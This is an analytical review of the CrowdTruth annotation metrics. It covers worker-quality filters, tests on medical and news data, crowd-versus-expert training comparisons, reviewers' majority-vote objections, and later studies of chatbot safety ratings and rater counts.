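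Average worker-worker agreement is a limited check for like-minded dissenters. In a group of fifteen workers, for example, twelve might always give one answer and the other three always give another. Each of the three agrees perfectly with two people and not at all with twelve, so their average agreement is 2/14, or .14, compared with .79 for the majority. A worker who agrees with nobody scores 0. The minority therefore scores higher than a lone dissenter, but both score far below the majority, and a filter that removes low scorers could easily remove both. Each comparison also uses little data, because two workers who each label ten of the thirty sentences in a batch will share only about three.

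It is hard to know which unclear sentences to set aside, because careless workers make clear sentences look unclear. The sentence scores depend on which workers remain, and the worker scores depend on which sentences remain. In *The Three Sides of CrowdTruth*, Aroyo and Welty (2014) found that accounting for the quality of the sentences and relations significantly improved the worker metrics. A 2018 revision of the metrics built the dependence between scores into the formulas.

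### Tests on medical sentences

Soberón and colleagues tested the filters on two sets of 90 medical sentences, with 15 workers per sentence. Workers for the first set all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. CrowdFlower recruited workers for the second set through many channels. After dropping people who had labelled only one or two sentences, the researchers had 110 workers in the first set and 93 in the second. They read the answers and marked 12 workers in the first set and 20 in the second as poor.

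The disagreement metrics found all 12 poor workers in the first set but only half of the 20 in the second. Poor workers had supplied about 11% of the judgments in the first set and 30% in the second. That may be why the metrics did worse on the second set, since a worker's score depends on other workers' answers.

The second set therefore needed some other evidence, and the researchers turned to the words that workers had entered to justify their answers. An earlier trial with 35 sentences had suggested four warning signs:

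- text that contained no valid words
- the same text in both of the boxes provided, one for words from the sentence and one for an explanation
- the same text for every sentence
- NONE or OTHER ticked together with a relation

The last of these could easily be an honest misunderstanding. In the second set, 22 workers did it, more than the number of poor workers.

A weighted combination of these signs and the disagreement metrics raised accuracy on the second set from 88% to 95%, and the F-measure from .66 to .88. Calling every worker good would already have been 78% accurate, so the F-measure is the more telling figure. If the 95% and .88 describe all 93 workers, the combined filter caught 18 or 19 of the 20 poor workers and wrongly flagged three or four good ones. (The paper later gives the number of poor workers as 26, but its accuracy figures fit 20.)

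The explanation checks were not much use alone. In the first set, they flagged 14 workers whom the disagreement metrics had not. By the researchers' own reading these were false alarms, because the metrics had already identified all 12 poor workers. The gain in the second set came from combining the two kinds of evidence. Soberón and colleagues called the result promising and said it needed more data.

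Other figures from the same year are higher. The April report gives an accuracy of .99 for spam detection, and *Measuring crowd truth for medical relation extraction* gives .98 for detecting low-quality workers. But accuracy can be high simply because poor workers are rare. In the first set of 90 sentences, a filter that flagged nobody would have scored 89%. The second set is a more informative test because it had enough poor workers to make the task hard.

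### The same metrics on news events

Inel and colleagues tried the metrics on their 70 possible events from *The New York Times*. Workers judged whether a marked phrase referred to an event and, in four separate tasks, chose its type or identified its location, time or participants. Fifteen workers answered each question. The method requires a fixed and fairly short list of options, because workers would otherwise have little chance to agree. The researchers drew up a list for each task. The options for location, for example, ranged from continents to streets and types of building.

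A first trial of the event-type task, on 35 phrases, used the medical template with few changes. The worker metrics flagged 15 people, and the explanation checks flagged another 10. The researchers then manually identified five more who had given contradictory answers, such as "no event" followed by a type of event. They redesigned the form to prevent those combinations, so they no longer had to screen workers for them.

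In the main experiment, the F-measure for finding poor workers was .91 for participants, .89 for event type, .82 for location and .81 for time. The location and time scores were lower for different reasons. One worker marked "Apple's glass cube on Fifth Avenue" as a location and classified it as commercial, a building, a road and a street. The metric that counts ticks per sentence flagged this worker as a spammer, although others had partly agreed. For time, more than half the sentences contained no time, and most workers correctly answered "not applicable". Agreement was so high that a single different answer could get someone flagged.

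Adding the explanation checks raised accuracy by at least 5%, to more than 92%. These figures are probably somewhat high, because Inel and colleagues examined every flagged worker and the best-ranked ones but only some in between, where missed spammers are most likely to be. They concluded that the metrics are domain-independent. The formulas transferred between domains with little trouble, but how well they worked depended on the list of options and on how often one answer dominated.

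### A later test of the assumption

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether filters of this kind remove spammers or dissenters. They used the later version of the CrowdTruth worker score, which multiplies a worker's agreement with the crowd by their agreement with other individuals and adjusts for ambiguous items. They had two datasets, one of 123 people's ratings of harmful language and one of 207 crowd workers' answers to a survey about their work. Both record which participants failed quality checks.

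On the harmful-language ratings, filtering by the CrowdTruth score soon became less accurate than removing nobody. It also reduced the variety of answers more than any other method tested. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, and hardly any clicked at random. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with many people, so a filter based on agreement keeps them and removes people with unusual opinions.

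Medical sentences are an easier test for the filters than opinions are. A worker who says that methylergometrine is a symptom of bleeding has made a mistake, whereas an unusual view of what counts as harmful may be sincere. The 2013 experiments could also catch some workers who repeated the same answer. A batch with eight different seed relations exposes a worker who always ticks TREATS, and one of the explanation checks looked for repeated text. Fleisig and colleagues could not test the filters on the 2013 medical data, which was no longer available. On their own two datasets, which both concern opinions, they found it best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators, but Soberón and colleagues had judged more than a fifth of the workers in their second set to be poor.

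## Later tests, criticism and use, from 2014 to 2026

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty drew on their experience with annotation to argue that seven "myths" underlie the way teams collect labelled data: that each example has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per example is enough, that experts annotate better, that all examples count equally, and that labels stay valid forever.

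Their experiments support some of these criticisms better than others. The split votes on single sentences are good evidence against relying on one annotator. The case against experts is weaker, since in 2013 the experts were much better than the crowd at choosing the single best reading. Aroyo and Welty had barely begun to study whether labels become outdated. As an example, they thought annotators would have labelled Osama bin Laden a hero in the 1990s and a terrorist after 2001.

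### From disagreement to truth

Aroyo and Welty based the article on a much larger claim, that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement and consensus. The annotation data cannot support this claim, because workers judged what a sentence expresses, not whether the relation holds in the world. Readers can disagree about whether the sentence on DDT and typhus states that antibiotics treat typhus, even if they all know that antibiotics do.

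The data does support the narrower claim that some sentences have several reasonable readings and that a single label hides this. But Aroyo and Welty still had to treat some answers as wrong. They counted it as a mistake when medical experts marked the hemophilia sentence as stating a cause. If truth were consensus, experts who agreed with one another would be right, at least among experts. Aroyo and Welty preferred the crowd's more literal reading because it gives a machine better examples. That standard is sensible, but it does not come from counting votes. They also removed careless workers instead of treating their answers as another perspective.

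Elsewhere in the article, they refer to a "range of reasonable interpretations", which fits the data much better. Someone who thinks there are plain facts about typhus can still use the sentence-relation score.

### Training a classifier on crowd labels

The 2013 papers had left open whether this kind of data trains better systems. In 2015, Dumitrache and colleagues tested it on 902 sentences from medical abstracts, using the relation CAUSES. They trained the same relation extractor on four sets of labels for the same sentences:

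- the yes-or-no judgment of one medical student, who had just taken the US licensing exam, on whether the seed relation was present (the "expert" labels)
- the crowd's sentence-relation scores, with a cutoff to separate positive from negative examples
- the answer of one randomly chosen worker
- the guess from distant supervision, with no human reader

The researchers trained on four fifths of the sentences and tested on the rest, repeating this five times so that every sentence was used for testing. The answer key consisted of 755 sentences on which crowd and expert agreed and 147 that the researchers judged themselves. They left out sentences they could not settle, and pointed out that this put a method designed for ambiguity at a disadvantage.

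In 2017, Dumitrache and colleagues added the relation TREATS and extended the crowd's labels to 3,984 sentences, 975 of which experts had also labelled. The table gives the F-measure of the trained extractor, with the crowd's cutoff at .5.

| Training labels | CAUSES, expert-labelled set | TREATS, expert-labelled set | CAUSES, 3,984 sentences | TREATS, 3,984 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | .642 | .854 | .640 | .880 |
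| Expert | .638 | .832 | – | – |
| Distant supervision | .575 | .856 | .619 | .736 |
| One worker | .483 | .811 | – | – |

The CAUSES figures for the expert-labelled set are identical in the 2015 and 2017 papers, so the later paper does not independently confirm them.

For the CAUSES relation, Dumitrache and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference between crowd and expert labels (p = .016) and concluded that the crowd's labels were at least as good as the experts', if not better. But they used McNemar's test, which compares the accuracy of two extractors, not their F-measure, by counting the sentences that only one of them gets right. The expert-trained extractor was more accurate (.818, versus .784 for the crowd-trained one). If the test and the accuracy figures describe the same predictions, the significant difference favors the experts.

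The crowd's small lead in F-measure also depends on the cutoff. The crowd's labels matched the answer key best at a cutoff of .7, scoring .907 against the experts' .844. Dumitrache and colleagues called this gap significant in 2015 and not significant in 2017, without explaining the change. An extractor trained on the crowd's labels at .7 scored only .613, below the .638 of one trained on the experts' labels. The team tried a range of cutoffs and reported that .5 produced the best extractor. For TREATS, the differences between crowd, expert and distant supervision were not significant. The crowd's labels therefore seem to have trained the extractor about as well as one medical student's did.

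That result is useful, but it does not show that disagreement helped. Fifteen workers did better than one, but they might also have done so with a majority vote, which keeps only the labels that at least half the workers chose. Neither paper trained an extractor on majority-vote labels from the same workers. The training weights in the 2015 study also reflected little of the disagreement. Dumitrache and colleagues had found that raw scores diluted the positive examples too much in such a small set, so they rescaled the positive examples' weights to between .85 and 1. A sentence that barely passed the cutoff therefore counted 85% as much as a unanimous one.

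With all 3,984 sentences, the crowd's labels did significantly better than distant supervision for both relations. For TREATS, distant supervision did better with fewer than 1,000 training sentences but got worse as more were added. Dumitrache and colleagues inferred that weighted labels help more than yes-or-no labels. However, the crowd's labels also came from people who had read the sentences, unlike those from distant supervision, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of weighting from the effect of human reading.

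In the larger study, fifteen workers cost $0.66 per sentence, and one expert judgment cost about $2.00. The crowd therefore cost about a third as much as an expert, although the paper gives the share as two thirds. The higher figure fits the 2015 set-up, in which workers also corrected the marked terms and gave the direction of the relation. At the published rates, those three tasks come to $1.25 per sentence. Dumitrache and colleagues said the experts' time limited them more than the cost did.

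### Do split votes mark difficult sentences?

Better evidence that disagreement carries information came from a change in the scoring. In *CrowdTruth Measures for Language Ambiguity*, Dumitrache and colleagues gave each of the 902 test sentences a weight. The weight is the sentence-relation score if that score reaches the cutoff, and 1 minus the score if it does not. Precision then becomes:

weighted precision = total weight of true positives / total weight of all sentences the extractor marks positive

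Recall changes in the same way. If an extractor makes most of its mistakes on sentences that divided the crowd, its weighted scores will be higher than its ordinary ones. Weighting raised the F-measure from .638 to .658 for the expert-trained extractor and from .575 to .606 for the one trained by distant supervision. Neither was trained on the crowd's votes, yet both tended to fail on sentences that the crowd found hard. The effect is modest, and the crowd's votes helped build the answer key.

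Benjamin Good's group at the Scripps Research Institute used a more independent benchmark in *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing*. They took 60 sentences from EU-ADR, an existing collection of medical abstracts. Three experts had annotated each abstract, and the published version included only relations that at least two of them had marked. It did not show which relations all three had marked, so Good's group obtained the original annotations from the collection's creators.

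Ten workers judged each sentence, after a quiz that 32 of 168 applicants passed. On the 20 sentences where all three experts agreed, the crowd's top answer always matched theirs. Average agreement among the workers was 92% on those sentences and 50% on the other 40. The crowd's top answer differed from the published one on 17 sentences, all among the other 40.

Workers' disagreement can point to problems in a finished gold standard, but someone still has to read the sentence to identify the problem. In one case the annotation had marked "cyclooxygenase", an enzyme, as a drug, when the sentence was about drugs that inhibit it. Good's group said their agreement score corresponded directly to Aroyo and Welty's sentence clarity, but they calculated it from the workers' vote shares, adjusted for quiz results, without using the cosine.

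### The majority-vote objection

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) compared CrowdTruth with majority vote on four tasks. It compared the labels themselves, without training a system on them. If no label reached half the votes, majority vote took the most popular one. The table gives F-measures, with CrowdTruth at its best cutoff for each task.

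| Task | CrowdTruth | Majority vote | Experts | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | .908 | .847 | .895 | .6 |
| Events in tweets | .955 | .932 | – | .4 |
| Events in news | .956 | .544 | .963 | .05 |
| Keywords for sounds | .843 | .450 | .258 | .1 |

Several reviewers for the journal *Semantic Web*, which publishes its reviews, doubted that the comparison was fair. Gerhard Wohlgenannt, reviewing *Empirical Methodology* in 2017, expected that lowering the majority-vote threshold, perhaps to 30% of the workers, would give similar results. In the methylergometrine sentence, for example, eight of the fifteen workers chose TREATS and five chose PREVENTS, so a 50% threshold keeps only TREATS. A 30% threshold keeps both relations, as does a threshold of .5 on the sentence-relation score.

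The two methods differ because the cosine also depends on how the other votes are distributed. A relation with five votes scores .45 if the other ten votes all go to one other relation, and .85 if they go to ten different ones, although its vote share is the same in both cases. Whether this difference improves the labels is unknown, since the revised paper still sets the threshold for majority vote at one half.

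A lower threshold would probably close much of the gap on news and sounds. The best cutoff for news was so low that almost any word a worker marked counted as an event. For sounds, Dumitrache and colleagues accepted every keyword from the remaining workers as correct, so a method that kept more keywords could only do better.

Wohlgenannt also objected that the best cutoff varied widely by task, and that a badly chosen cutoff would do worse than majority vote. Dumitrache and colleagues replied that teams should choose the cutoff as they would any trade-off between precision and recall. Where no answer key exists, they suggested a low cutoff for open-ended tasks and a higher one for fixed lists of options. They hoped eventually to use the scores directly, without cutoffs.

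Wohlgenannt's third complaint was that one of the paper's authors had decided the correct answer wherever the crowd and the experts disagreed, which Wohlgenannt thought biased the results. An anonymous referee who reviewed *Empirical Methodology* in March 2018 asked whether the authors were more reliable than the experts. In a second review that June, the same referee requested a test against the expert labels alone.

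Dumitrache and colleagues added that test, along with examples of what they considered expert errors. Against expert labels, CrowdTruth still beat majority vote on news and sounds, but the two did "essentially the same" on medical relations, the task for which Welty and Aroyo had developed the method. CrowdTruth's lead of .908 to .847 on that task therefore comes from the sentences that an author relabelled. Some of those decisions are debatable. For example, one sentence describes epidermal nevus syndrome as a disorder "characterized by distinctive skin lesions". The author sided with the crowd, which had given CAUSES a score of .98, but a literal reader could well agree with the expert, who said that the sentence does not state a cause.

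Another reviewer had called majority vote a "weak baseline" in 2017 and asked for comparisons with stronger methods, such as ones that estimate each worker's skill. The revised paper discusses these methods but does not test them. Wohlgenannt was satisfied with the revisions and recommended acceptance, but two anonymous referees recommended rejection in the following round.

### CrowdTruth 2.0

In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) rewrote the metrics so that the scores for workers, items and labels depend on one another. Disagreeing with others on an unclear sentence lowers a worker's score less, and a low-scoring worker's vote does less to make a sentence look unclear. Every score starts at 1, and the program recalculates each kind of score from the others until the numbers stop changing.

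The new version also replaces the cosine in the sentence-relation score with a weighted share of the vote:

score(s, r) = total quality of the workers who chose r / total quality of all workers who labelled s

If six of ten workers choose TREATS and all ten have the same quality, TREATS scores .60. If those six have a quality of 1 and the other four have .5, it scores 6/8, or .75.

The new score fixes a flaw in the 2013 score, which was the same whether all the workers ticked both of two relations or half ticked one and half ticked the other. If the workers are equally good, the new score is the share of workers who ticked the relation, so both relations score 1 in the first case and .5 in the second. Wohlgenannt had suggested using this share with a lower threshold.

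A worker's quality score still depends on agreement with other workers, which caused the problem when Fleisig and colleagues used the score as a filter. The weighted vote gives less influence to people who often hold a minority view, so the majority looks more united than it was. Dumitrache and colleagues published the formulas as ongoing work, without an experiment comparing them with the earlier formulas.

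### Safety ratings and the number of raters

Welty left IBM for Google in the summer of 2014, and Aroyo later joined Google too. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected ratings of how safe a chatbot's replies were. For one part of the data, 123 people of varied ages and ethnic groups in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. The crowd's majority differed from a safety expert's label on 34% of them, usually because only the expert considered the conversation unsafe.

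Two people can understand a reply the same way and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they have different views of what is harmful. Clearer wording would help with the methylergometrine sentence but would not settle a difference in values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error or poor task design. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same rating. They cited *Truth Is a Lie* on the variety of perspectives but did not present DICES as a continuation of CrowdTruth.

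Other researchers have used the ratings to study language models. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behavior, includes a larger DICES set of 990 conversations, with an average of 72 responses per question.

Welty returned to the question of how many raters are enough in two papers he co-wrote. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that adding raters per item improved the reliability of evaluations more than adding items did. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) also accounted for the same person rating many items. With this included, detecting a difference in accuracy between two models took 2,500 ratings instead of 500 in simulations based on a set of toxic comments. One rater per item was enough for that comparison, but on DICES, measures that compare the whole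 spread of answers worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item.
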